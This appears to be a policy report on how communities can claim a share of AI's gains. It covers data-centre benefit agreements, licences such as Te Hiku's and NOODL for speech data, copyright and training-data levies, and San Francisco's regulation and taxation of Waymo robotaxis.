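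The promise of 100 per cent clean electricity has loose terms. Nuclear power counts, and so do renewable energy certificates from anywhere in the United States, which let a buyer claim clean power that someone else generated while its own building draws on the ordinary grid. A ten-year supply contract satisfies the duty for the agreement's full twenty years. An owner who secures only 80 per cent can settle the obligation with a single payment of $2.5 million on the eastern site or $5 million on the western one. At 60 per cent, the payment doubles.

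Columbia Law School criticises the agreement for using flexible wording where it could have set measurable standards. It also notes that the project is expected to create only 300 full-time jobs. The developer promises "good faith efforts" to hire local people and will set percentage goals later. An observer told The Keystone (2025) that the whole deal was essentially an attempt to limit the harm the buildings could do. That description fits the clauses on noise, water and emergency costs, but the $20 million is an additional gain for the city.

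### Frederick County: a large offer, refused

Catellus, a property developer, plans a data-centre campus in Frederick County on the site of an aluminium smelter that has been idle since 2010. On 1 September 2026 it submitted a draft community benefit agreement. Frederick County's *Community Benefit Agreement Feedback* (2026) page lists $40 million for a community centre and recreation, $30 million for a primary school, $14.5 million for job training and $10.5 million for preserving farmland. Landscaping, a community solar project and a fire engine would have brought the total to $111 million.

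Catellus also offered to cut the planned floor space by 3.3 million square feet, nearly 20 per cent. The project's maximum allocation of drinking water would have fallen from 1.5 million gallons a day to 300,000 once a new system could supply treated wastewater for cooling. Catellus accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels at the boundary, where the zoning allowed 70.

In return, the county would have frozen the site's zoning for eight years, with a possible extension of up to five years. Catellus already had this protection on part of the land. The Federation notes that any county action that reduced density or restricted use would automatically have been a breach, and the county might then have had to return money and pay penalties. The county could still have applied county-wide health and safety rules.

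County law requires officials to negotiate such agreements in the open, so the county published the draft and invited comments. Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026), on the blog of Maryland's association of counties, announced the agreement as secured, although the planning commission and the county council had yet to consider it. On 14 September the county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, rejected it after hearing residents' concerns, as Gibson (2026) reports in *Frederick County Executive Rejected Proposed Deal With Data Center Developer*. Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) adds that she extended the county's pause on new data-centre applications to July 2027.

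The county gave up $111 million and kept the right to change its rules. That may be a good trade if Catellus still wants secure zoning on the rest of the site, since it would have to make a better offer. It is a bad trade if the company can build much the same campus under its 2021 agreement with the county, because residents would then get the data centres without the school or the water savings.

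A tax might eventually be worth more than either. A subcommittee that advised Frederick County on data centres listed a tax on their equipment as its first recommendation, ahead of compulsory benefits agreements. The county needs state authority to levy the tax, and Catellus had agreed to support the necessary legislation. The subcommittee wanted to make the agreements part of site-plan approval, where *Sheetz* may limit what a county can demand.

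### Which clauses could a town enforce?

The most dependable clauses let a town collect money without going to court, as Lancaster's letter of credit does. Under the draft, once the letter is in place, drawing on it is the city's only remedy for a missed payment, but this matters little if the letter covers the full amount. Marysville can recover up to three years of tax if operations stop for more than a year, and it has a claim on the property to secure the debt. El Paso can reduce its tax grants if the developer employs too few people, and Warrenton's developer must make extra payments if it does not create 70 jobs. The Federation's conclusion that none of the ten agreements contains binding job requirements is therefore too harsh on these two.

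A figure that the parties describe as a projection is hard to enforce in court. Pima County's agreement gives sums for several kinds of community spending, but the developer alone decides whether to spend them. Marysville's agreement describes its 50 jobs as "good-faith estimates". Either developer can fall short of these figures without breaking the contract.

Festus and DeKalb gave up the right to consequential damages, which compensate for losses that follow indirectly from a breach. If a developer broke its promises on roads and a nearby factory moved away as a result, Festus could not claim the lost tax revenue. Commercial contracts often contain such waivers, and DeKalb can still ask a court to order the developer to keep its promises. Pima County's agreement rules out both consequential damages and court orders of that kind. Disputes over renewable energy go only to talks and then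 to non-binding mediation, so the developer could abandon its renewable-energy commitment without legal penalty under the agreement.

A town also needs information to know whether a developer has broken a promise. DeKalb treats building plans as confidential and must let the developer review and redact documents before it answers a public records request. El Paso may inspect the site once a year, with an escort from the company. Festus recorded its contract publicly but gets no regular reports on water or energy. Lancaster's developer must report on clean energy to the city council every April, but the city can ask for a new noise test after a complaint only once every two years. Water utilities and environmental groups told the Federation that they lack standard reports from individual data centres, so they cannot compare actual use with what the company promised.

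Most of the agreements let the developer transfer its rights without the town's consent, at least to related companies. In Marysville, the original developer is no longer liable once it has given notice. In Lancaster, the owners must get a buyer to take on every duty before they sell. But their liability is limited to the value of their interest in the property, and a construction lender will usually have first claim on that interest.

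Lancaster's draft also delays nearly all of the developer's duties until the developer has every final approval, has closed a construction loan and has started building. The exception is $250,000 for planning how to spend the development fund. Only the city and the owners can enforce the contract. The city's strongest remedy for broken promises on matters such as noise is a court order, which could stop operations.

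Towns have hardly tested these agreements because the data centres are new or unbuilt. Several people the Federation interviewed knew of no data centre that had ever closed, so the clauses on closing one and clearing the site remain untested.

### State rules

State lawmakers have mostly left these agreements to local governments. The Federation reviewed 12 state bills and executive orders on data centres, and its summary mentions none that would oblige a developer to sign a benefits agreement. Most deal with who pays for power lines and water supply, for example by giving data centres their own electricity rates. Pennsylvania's bill offers a model ordinance that towns may choose to adopt.

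Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has announced an executive order that requires developers to disclose information about energy costs, jobs, community engagement and environmental protection to receive certain state tax incentives. A developer can meet this requirement without paying the host town anything. A 2025 Kansas law weakened towns' bargaining position by exempting data centres that cost more than $250 million from state and local sales tax for 20 years. A Kansas town therefore cannot offer these data centres relief from that tax in exchange for a community fund.

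Local officials who have used CBAs told the Federation that they need zoning rules as well. An ordinance applies to every project, including those whose developers refuse to bargain, while a CBA can secure commitments suited to one site. One official advised towns to decide before a developer arrives whether they want data centres, where, and on what terms. That would have helped Lancaster, which began writing its data-centre rules only after its zoning officer had cleared the project.

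## Can communities set terms for the data that trains AI?

A town can bargain with a data-centre company because the company needs the town's land and services. A community that wants to set terms for training data needs similar leverage, and usually has it only while companies cannot get the data without asking. Once a recording or text is on the open web, anyone can copy it.

Two groups have tried to set terms for data they collected themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, controls access to its recordings and builds its own speech tools from them. Its community has gained working tools and skilled jobs. Lawyers in South Africa and Kenya wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which lets anyone use a dataset but asks users in rich countries to give something back. As of April 2026, NOODL covered one dataset and had no reported payments. For data that companies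 have already copied, the main proposal is a levy on AI revenue. This could cover far more data, but much of the money would probably not go to the people who supplied the data.

### Te Hiku Media's archive

Te Hiku began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five iwi, or tribes. Its staff recorded interviews with elders and set up tape recorders, and later cameras, at community meetings. The station's history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), describes how the station digitised thousands of hours of this material and found that transcribing it by hand took too long. In 2018 the station won a grant to teach computers Māori. The project produced Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool, and the first synthetic Māori voice.

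The tools have improved since then. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, some of it in English, and that the share of words the model got wrong fell from 27 to 10 per cent. Te Hiku also switched to a newer kind of model, so the extra data does not explain all of the gain.

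The same paper shows what the community gains by controlling the model as well as the data. Many people in the Far North pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like "hakarongo". One new version of the model made fewer errors overall but began to misspell such words, turning *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. Te Hiku's language specialists held the version back. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the problem, and solved it with about 90 hours of Māori speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that mixed the two languages. A company that looked only at the error rate might well have released the faulty version.

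Te Hiku regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, not their owner, and its Kaitiakitanga License is named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence's main principles, according to Mahelona's talk on Te Hiku's methods, *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), are that users should build Māori capability and return benefits to the community the data came from. The station worries that Māori would be "colonised digitally", in the licence's words, if it simply opened its tools and data to everyone.

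Te Hiku Media's detailed terms vary by tool. People who upload recordings to Kaituhi remain their guardians, and no one may use Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of recordings made in its Rongo app, but may train its models on them only for purposes that fit Māori custom and help the Māori language.

Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress, and a court might struggle to apply terms that depend on values and custom. But the licence matters less than Te Hiku's control of the archive, because outsiders have to ask for the unpublished recordings. Mahelona requires a second login step because collaborators' passwords could be a weak point. Other holders of recordings can also set conditions before sharing them. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, announced terms for archive recordings in an agreement involving Te Hiku. The terms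 bar anyone from profiting from access, limit reuse to what the parties agreed, and call for a review of how well the tools handle dialects.

The community has benefited mainly in kind. Learners can use an app that corrects their pronunciation as they speak, and nine of the eleven people on Te Hiku's data-science project were Indigenous when Leoni and colleagues wrote.

Te Hiku cannot protect Māori speech that is already online. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori, according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023). Whisper's Māori audio was more than three times what Te Hiku's early model was trained on. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that Whisper's developers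 consult Māori and, if necessary, retrain the model without the Māori recordings. Anyone who had already downloaded Whisper would still have had the old version.

### How does NOODL work?

The NOODL licence grew out of a copyright problem. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, had used JW300, a dataset made from text in many African languages on the Jehovah's Witnesses website. When the researchers asked lawyers whether this was allowed, they learned that the site's copyright notice ruled out text and data mining. In *The NOODL license*, a 2025 talk, Omino recounts that they had to give up the dataset because an American organisation owned the copyright in the translations.

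Researchers then made their own recordings of speakers, which is expensive, so they needed funders. Many funders require grantees to release data under Creative Commons Zero (CC0), which waives all rights in a work. As a result, a large technology company can use the recordings for free and bring a product to market before the African researchers can.

Omino, a lawyer at Strathmore University in Nairobi, and Chijioke Okorie, a law scholar at the University of Pretoria, wrote NOODL with colleagues as an alternative. They launched it in Dakar in September 2024. The Igbo words *Nwulite Obodo* refer to building up a community.

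The licence sorts users by country. It defines developing countries as those the World Bank does not class as high-income, including Kenya, Brazil and China.

| | User in a developing country | User in a high-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the data | Owes nothing | Must provide the royalty or other benefit that the dataset's provider asks for |
| When sharing an adapted version | Uses the same licence, and must check where recipients are before sending it to a rich country | Uses the same licence, and owes a benefit for sharing as well as for use |
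| Credit to contributors | Required | Required |

Suppose a French company wants to use Kenyan speech recordings for a voice assistant. The recordings' licence requires it to contact the provider and ask what the community wants in return. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, mention money, access to computers, staff and equal partnership in building the product. The company must deliver the benefit before it uses the recordings. The licence sets no rate or minimum, so what the community gets depends on how well the provider negotiates.

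NOODL comes with a form, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, on which contributors can record who did what and agree in advance what percentage of any proceeds each should receive. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by CIPIT, Omino's research centre. If the World Bank reclassifies a country as high-income, users there have five years to adjust.

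NOODL's supporters disagree about what a user in a developing country may sell. Okorie and Omino write that such users may sell products made from the data only outside Africa and the developing world, and the centre's summary gives the same rule. But in a talk, Omino described access for African developers as equivalent to CC0, which would mean no conditions. Tarkowski's *noodl* (2026), a study for the European think tank Open Future, finds no general limit on commercial use in the licence. If Okorie and Omino's article is right, a start-up in Nairobi could sell a dictation app built on NOODL data in Berlin but not in Kenya, which would defeat much of the licence's purpose.

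### The first NOODL dataset

Maseno University in western Kenya became the first user. Its researchers worked with speakers of Dholuo, a language spoken by 4 to 5 million people in Kenya and Tanzania. According to Maseno University's *Common Voice* page on the pilot, communities with a history of exploitation may see little reason to give their data to foreign companies for nothing. Workshop participants learned how licences differ and chose NOODL.

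*DhoNam* (2025), the Maseno Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence's page describing a speech dataset, forbids users to clone the speakers' voices or try to identify them. The team collected about 51 hours of speech in October and November 2025 from 59 people who read sentences aloud into their phones. The Mozilla Foundation and a German government programme paid for the work.

The same page weakens the licence's main condition. NOODL requires users in rich countries to provide a benefit before they start, but the page only "encourages" them to set up partnerships that bring benefits such as translation tools, scholarships or jobs, and it sets no price. A company could reasonably conclude that it owed nothing. The page also forbids users to pass the dataset on, although the licence is designed to let them share it on the same terms.

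A company that found NOODL's terms inconvenient could get Dholuo recordings elsewhere. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* offers 120 hours under CC0, although reviewers had validated only 30 of them. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* announces an openly licensed collection that includes Dholuo, and *AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes about 3,000 hours in Dholuo and four other Kenyan languages. The Maseno speakers would have more bargaining power if they offered something these collections lacked, such as medical conversations or a rare dialect.

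Tarkowski reports no payment or other benefit under NOODL, but the dataset had been public for only about four months when the study appeared, so this is weak evidence about the long run. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported NOODL's development, commissioned the study, which is sympathetic but still finds serious gaps. Tarkowski doubts that communities could enforce the benefit clause, because someone would have to monitor users. The benefit rules are incomplete, and the text does not guarantee the community a part in deciding what to ask for. The rules also require benefits from an American AI company but not from a Chinese one of the same size.

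Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, thought that NOODL drew the line between countries in the wrong place, since Brazil and China are far ahead of most of Africa in AI. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) first applied the lab's own licence, Esethu, to a set of isiXhosa recordings. According to Lelapa AI's *A Global First*, African organisations may use the recordings commercially, and companies from elsewhere pay fees that fund new data collection. The fees therefore apply to Chinese companies, but also to a start-up in Bolivia.

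### Does copyright cover a language?

Licences like NOODL rely mainly on copyright, which protects how people express things but not facts or ideas. The US Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991). A small telephone company could prove that a publisher had copied listings from its directory, because four false entries it had planted appeared in the copy. The company still lost because names and telephone numbers are facts, and listing them alphabetically takes no creativity.

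No one owns the copyright in Dholuo's vocabulary, grammar or pronunciation. A recording of someone speaking Dholuo is protected by copyright, but Omino points out that the copyright belongs to whoever made the recording. A university or radio station that records speakers therefore holds the right, and the speakers benefit only if that organisation looks after their interests. European Union law separately protects investment in a database, but only for makers based in the Union, so a Kenyan university does not qualify.

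Copyright still matters because a developer has to copy recordings to train on them. The dispute is about whether the law allows that copying without permission. Where it does, a developer does not need a copyright licence and can ignore any conditions the licence sets.

Several countries allow text and data mining, which means copying works to analyse them by computer. In the European Union, research organisations may mine anything they can lawfully access, and a contract cannot override this right. Companies may do so too, unless the owner has reserved the rights, which for online material requires a notice that software can read. A radio station that wants to keep its website out of commercial training has to post that notice before a company copies the site. Japan allows copying for analysis unless it unreasonably harms the owner. Singapore also allows it and invalidates contract terms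 that forbid it. But the European and Singaporean rules require lawful access to the work, so they do not oblige anyone to hand over a private archive.

When American courts decide whether copying is fair use, they consider factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found for AI companies on training. *Bartz v. Anthropic* held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and the company later settled with the authors. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the authors lost because they had shown little harm to their sales, though the judge thought that training without permission would often be illegal. The developer lost in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, which concerned a legal search tool trained on a rival's summaries of court cases. A federal district court in Delaware held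 in February 2025 that this training was not fair use, and the Third Circuit reached the same result on appeal on 29 September 2026. The Third Circuit distinguished the tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI is fair use.

These cases suggest that a community has a better claim if it sells something the AI competes with. A company that trained a Māori transcription service on Te Hiku's recordings would be in a similar position to ROSS, because its service would compete with Kaituhi. A general chatbot that picked up some Māori from the same recordings would be closer to the California cases. Either way, the damages might be small. American law allows statutory damages, which need no proof of loss, only for works registered in time with the US Copyright Office, and few community archives are likely to have registered theirs.

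### Proving what a model was trained on

A community that suspects a company of using its data must usually prove it. Text models sometimes repeat what they have memorised, which can be strong evidence. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics almost word for word. A speech recogniser rarely produces such evidence, because it transcribes the current speaker and does not reproduce the voices it was trained on.

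Planted errors, like the false telephone listings, would in principle show that a model had trained on the archive, since a model that correctly spelled an invented word could have learned it only there. But few people who record an endangered language would want invented words in it.

Researchers have also developed statistical tests that check whether a model does unusually well on a particular example, which could mean it was trained on that example. On very large models, these tests often do little better than guessing, and a model may do well on a Māori sentence only because it was trained on similar ones.

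Developers have the best evidence of what their models were trained on but seldom publish it. OpenAI reported how many hours of each language it used to train Whisper, its speech recognition model, but not which recordings. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose its records, but it has to be brought in the right country. Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its main training claim against Stability AI in London in 2025 because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

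The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, large developers name the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much data they took from each. A tribal radio station's website would probably be too small to appear.

### Secrecy, contract and physical control

Okorie and Omino note that a right to license data can also come from contracts, confidentiality or technical locks. These often give a community more leverage than copyright does.

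| Source of control | Whom it binds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | Anyone who copies the work | An exception or fair use permits the copying |
| Contract | Only those who agreed to it | Someone else obtains a copy |
| Secrecy | Those who break a confidence or knowingly use what someone else leaked | The data becomes public |
| Physical control | Everyone who has no copy | A copy gets out |

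A contract can cover facts that copyright does not. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced the terms of sale of a CD-ROM of telephone listings, even though it assumed that the listings had no copyright. A contract can also require reports, audits or a share of revenue, and the community can sue over a missed payment without arguing about fair use.

A community's terms bind a company only if the company accepts them. In 2024 a federal court in California held that Meta's terms of use did not stop a firm from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Datasets that users can download without an account raise a similar problem. Maseno's recordings are on Mozilla's Data Collective, a platform that aims to let providers keep control of what they share. If users have to sign in and accept the terms, Maseno has a contract claim against users who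 break them, even in places where copying for training is legal.

Privacy law can also help, because a recognisable voice is personal data in the European Union, Kenya and many other places. The rights it gives belong to each speaker, not to the community, so one person may be able to withdraw a recording but cannot negotiate on behalf of everyone who speaks the language.

Physical control is the strongest of the four for unpublished data, because it works without a court. It is also expensive, and most language communities do not have Te Hiku's engineers and language specialists. A community can also hold back what it has not yet produced. Flu vaccine makers pay the World Health Organization partly because they will need next season's viruses. Similarly, a company whose speech model fails on Far North Māori needs new recordings and people who can correct its mistakes. A community could sell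 that work repeatedly, even if the company already has all its old broadcasts.

### Levies for data already taken

Contracts and locked servers do not help with the billions of web pages that developers have already copied, and the people who wrote those pages cannot bargain one by one. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) therefore proposed an early version of a levy, in which a public body bargains for everyone.

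The proposed public data trust would be a national institution in a country with many AI developers, such as the United States or Britain. Its trustees would collect training data by scraping the web and license it to commercial developers for a share of the revenue from their models. The trust would also check that participating developers used only its data. The money would go to funds that support people who produce the kinds of work in the training data. Royalties on an image generator, for example, could pay for grants to artists. Because the charge depends on revenue, the funds would grow as AI replaced more human work.

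Chan and colleagues suggest that, besides money, the trust could require audits or limits on how developers release their models, which would give the public some say over the technology. This is closer to what Te Hiku wants than a simple tax would be. But the trust has leverage only if developers need its data, and they can already scrape the web or use the copies they have. Chan and colleagues rely on regulation and other incentives to bring developers in, and acknowledge that creating the trust would take considerable political will. They also see a risk that developers will turn to AI-generated data instead.

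A government can avoid this bargaining problem by making payment compulsory. In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's industry ministry proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue as royalties, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. One non-profit body would collect the money and distribute it to rights holders, largely through their existing societies. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a text-and-data-mining exception instead. The ministry took public comments into early 2026.

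Older levies show how such money can be collected and distributed. Canada has long charged a levy on blank cassettes and CDs and passed it to musicians, because nobody could track who copied which song at home. Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 has a similar levy. Its first payment gave 1.2 billion naira, or about $840,000, to each of three societies for writers, musicians and film makers, according to The Arthub's *PAWA commends Nigeria for Copyright Levy Fund payment to writers, creatives* (2026). Both levies charge for copying that owners cannot trace, though neither was designed for AI.

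A levy covers much more than licences can, including data that developers scraped years ago. Nobody has to prove that a particular model used a particular text, and contributors do not have to organise or hire a lawyer. A levy has to be compulsory to work, since companies have largely ignored the voluntary Cali Fund.

This coverage comes with a much weaker link to any particular community. Suppose a law took 1 per cent of a speech product's $100 million revenue and divided it in proportion to each language's hours of training audio. Māori made up 1,381 of the 680,000 hours used to train Whisper, so with a similar mix Māori speakers would receive about $2,000 of the $1 million. Distribution through copyright societies could be worse for them, because the societies pay registered authors and performers, and an elder whose stories a radio station recorded may be neither. A national trust in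 the United States would have little reason to send anything to Kenya, although Kenyan text is in the models.

Governments could correct some of this by reserving part of the money for language communities, much as the Cali Fund does for Indigenous peoples and local communities. The amounts would depend on politics rather than on how much each community's data contributed.

A compulsory licence also removes the right to refuse. That may be acceptable to a novelist who mainly wants to be paid, but it would be a loss for Te Hiku, which wants to decide who uses Māori speech and for what. The Indian proposal would not cover a private archive, since a developer without permission to enter has no lawful access, but it would cover whatever the owners had published.

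### The case for plain open licences

Many researchers think small languages need more data sharing rather than more conditions on data use. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says African language researchers depend heavily on reusing and resharing data. The JW300 dataset shows the harm restrictions can do, because Africans building tools for African languages lost access to it.

Conditions may also keep a language out of AI products. A company choosing which languages to add to a voice assistant may decide that 51 hours of Dholuo are not worth a negotiation. It would then use an open dataset or leave Dholuo out, and the community would receive no payment either way. If the company left Dholuo out, speakers would also lose a tool they might have liked. There is little evidence on how often companies make this choice, but it is a real risk for a language with few wealthy customers.

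Local researchers bear some of the burden too. Adapted versions of Wikipedia text, for example, must carry the same Creative Commons licence. NOODL has its own rule of this kind, so a student who combines Wikipedia text with NOODL data in a new dataset may be unable to obey both. Okorie and Omino acknowledge that a growing number of licences could confuse people and that researchers need tools to check which ones are compatible. NOODL's benefit-sharing requirement also depends on location rather than wealth, so a doctoral student in Leeds owes a benefit while a billionaire's company in Shenzhen does not.

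Some Māori make a related criticism of their own institutions. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data and culture, complains that an online dictionary charges its users, and that Māori who coined words for phones and printers did not share them, which kept the words from coming into common use. A language survives by being used, so fees and restrictions on access can harm it even when its own community imposes them.

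NOODL's supporters reply that openness helps whoever has the most computing power. In an invented example from Okorie and Omino, similar to the story of Thuy, the Vietnamese labeller, a global company turns a free dataset of 20 African languages into a translation tool that local schools cannot afford. Tarkowski adds that large companies reach the market so quickly that local developers may never get a chance to compete.

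The reply is persuasive about speed but less so about access. The open dataset remains available after the company has used it, so a local group could still build a cheaper tool if it had the money and computers. Withholding the data from Google would not give a Nairobi start-up computing power, but a NOODL agreement that included computing time would. If speed is the main worry, a simpler solution might be to give local developers exclusive use of the data for a fixed period, say two years, and then open it to everyone. This would bring in no royalties, but researchers abroad would not have to negotiate for access.

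Communities often can't choose the licence for their data because the funder has already chosen it. Creative Commons, which wrote the standard open licences, acknowledged in February 2026 that these licences cannot prevent extractive reuse of open material. It has worked with major research funders to make its most permissive terms the norm, and is now asking whether it should also support community licences such as NOODL. Okorie and Omino want funders to let grantees choose from a range of open licences. A community could then release everyday speech openly and keep its elders' recordings under stricter terms.

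## Can people exposed to AI deployment claim a share?

The licences for Māori and Dholuo speech cover recordings that people chose to make. Driverless taxis collect data from cyclists and pedestrians who didn't choose to provide it. These people have a reasonable claim to a share, because the company learns from its encounters with them and they bear some of the harm from its mistakes, but few of them can bargain for one.

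*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes San Francisco as a "real-time testing lab for robotaxis". No public agreement there shares the operator's gains with the people who use its streets. The city taxes driverless fares and spends half the money on safer streets, but voters approved the tax to offset congestion.

### How a system learns from the people around it

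Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tests its cars on closed courses, then in phases on public roads. The cars still encounter situations on city streets that its engineers did not plan for. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation before moving. With so many lights out, the requests piled up, and cars stopped in the road while waiting for replies.

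Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars got through 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday of the outage, and that the company promised to improve its software in response. The people stuck behind stalled cars lost part of their day, while Waymo's passengers in Phoenix and Austin will get cars that handle power cuts better.

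Exposure also produces the evidence a company needs for a permit. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of driverless cars must test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service. Everyone who shares the road with the cars during those tests helps produce the safety record the company's income depends on.

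The amount owed to residents is uncertain. One cyclist's near miss adds almost nothing to the software, just as one Reddit post adds almost nothing to a language model. Residents may also gain more than they lose. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025, after 56.7 million driverless miles, that the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. If a pedestrian is safer beside a Waymo than beside an ordinary taxi, a claim based on extra risk of injury fails. Residents could still claim a share for what the software learned from them, or for harms that crash figures leave out, such as a stalled car blocking a fire engine.

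Some exposed people are also customers. Hanley and colleagues describe Muse, a company that has begun building brain-data models into its headbands, and note that developers train such models partly on data from wearable devices. Someone who buys a headband can take it off at any time and, unlike a pedestrian at a crossing, can read the terms first.

### Who decides what driverless cars may do in San Francisco?

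More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymos blocked streets, and some ran out of battery and had to be towed. The cars were only part of the problem, and the city's transit agency apologised for its own failures that night. Mayor Daniel Lurie could not order Waymo to do anything differently next time. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that he instead wrote to California's transportation secretary, asking for working override controls, more openness around major events and proof that the cars can handle large incidents.

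SFMTA, the city's transport agency, explains why in its *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy*: California alone decides whether a company may operate, how many cars it runs and where.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether driverless cars may run, and within what limits | The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| Whether they may carry passengers | The state Public Utilities Commission |
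| What follows from a traffic violation | Police send the company a notice; the DMV can restrict its permit |
| Clearing cars from an emergency zone | Local emergency officials |
| Taxing fares | The city, with the state's authorisation |
| Access to the airport | The city, which owns it |

The state has recently given local officials somewhat more control. Since 1 July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic rule have been able to issue a notice, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Local emergency officials can also declare a zone closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* gives the same start date for these emergency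 provisions. During the fireworks three days later, manual overrides meant for public safety crews reportedly did not work as designed. That month a city supervisor also proposed fines for companies whose cars get in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

State officials can be much tougher when they choose. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and that another incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site. The company, which had already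 halted freeway rides in the state once that year, then took its cars off freeways in all its markets, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Road workers in other markets, such as Phoenix, therefore benefited too.

Two other cities have sought more control over driverless cars, but neither asked for a share of revenue. In September 2026 San Diego's council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how the cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reports that the Minneapolis council advanced an ordinance addressing safety and jobs, which would require a human monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car. The council scheduled the final vote for 1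 October, though the mayor had criticised the measure and could veto it.

### A tax that comes close to benefit sharing

San Francisco could not tax driverless rides until the California Legislature allowed it in *Assembly Bill No. 1184* (2018). The act lets the city tax each driverless ride that starts there, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Rise of the Robot Tax* (2018). Voters approved the tax in November 2019, and it runs until 2045.

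According to the San Francisco Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)*, the company pays 3.25 per cent of the fare, or 65 cents on a $20 ride within the city. The rate is 1.5 per cent if the passenger agreed to share the car. Rides in zero-emission cars were also taxed at 1.5 per cent until the end of 2024, so the tax on a typical trip in one of Waymo's electric cars has since more than doubled. Ride-hailing companies with human drivers pay the same rates.

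After 2 per cent for administration, half the money goes to public transport and half to street safety. The city's controller expected the tax to raise $30 million to $35 million a year, which would have meant roughly $75 million to $88 million for street safety over the first five years. By December 2024 the county transportation authority had committed $29.1 million to street safety, according to SFCTA's *TNC Tax*. The pandemic, which began within weeks of the tax, probably explains much of the gap. Most of the committed money pays for quick changes such as protected cycle lanes and safer crossings, and the rest pays for speed humps and similar measures on residential streets.

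Safer streets mostly benefit cyclists and pedestrians, so part of the money helps people who contributed. The tax does better here than the Cali Fund, whose rules take no account of where the sequences came from. But the tax rate reflects traffic, and neither what Waymo learns nor the risk it imposes affects the bill. The tax also applies only to fares from rides that start in the city. If a lesson from a San Francisco power cut helps Waymo sell more rides in Texas, San Francisco gets nothing from those rides.

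### What the city obtained where it could refuse

San Francisco has leverage over Waymo at its airport because it owns the site. In March 2025, after Waymo had sought access for some time, the city gave it a permit to map the airport's roads. In return, Waymo agreed to share some data with the city and not to use its cars to move commercial goods on airport property, according to the local news site Mission Local. The Teamsters union, which represents delivery drivers, had wanted the ban on goods in exchange for not fighting the deal.

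A second permit, in September 2025, let Waymo move in stages from tests with a driver to paid rides. *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office, mentions safety and reporting duties but no payment. Waymo may well pay a fee per trip, as taxis and ride-hailing cars usually do at airports, but that fee would cover the use of the airport's roads and kerbs.

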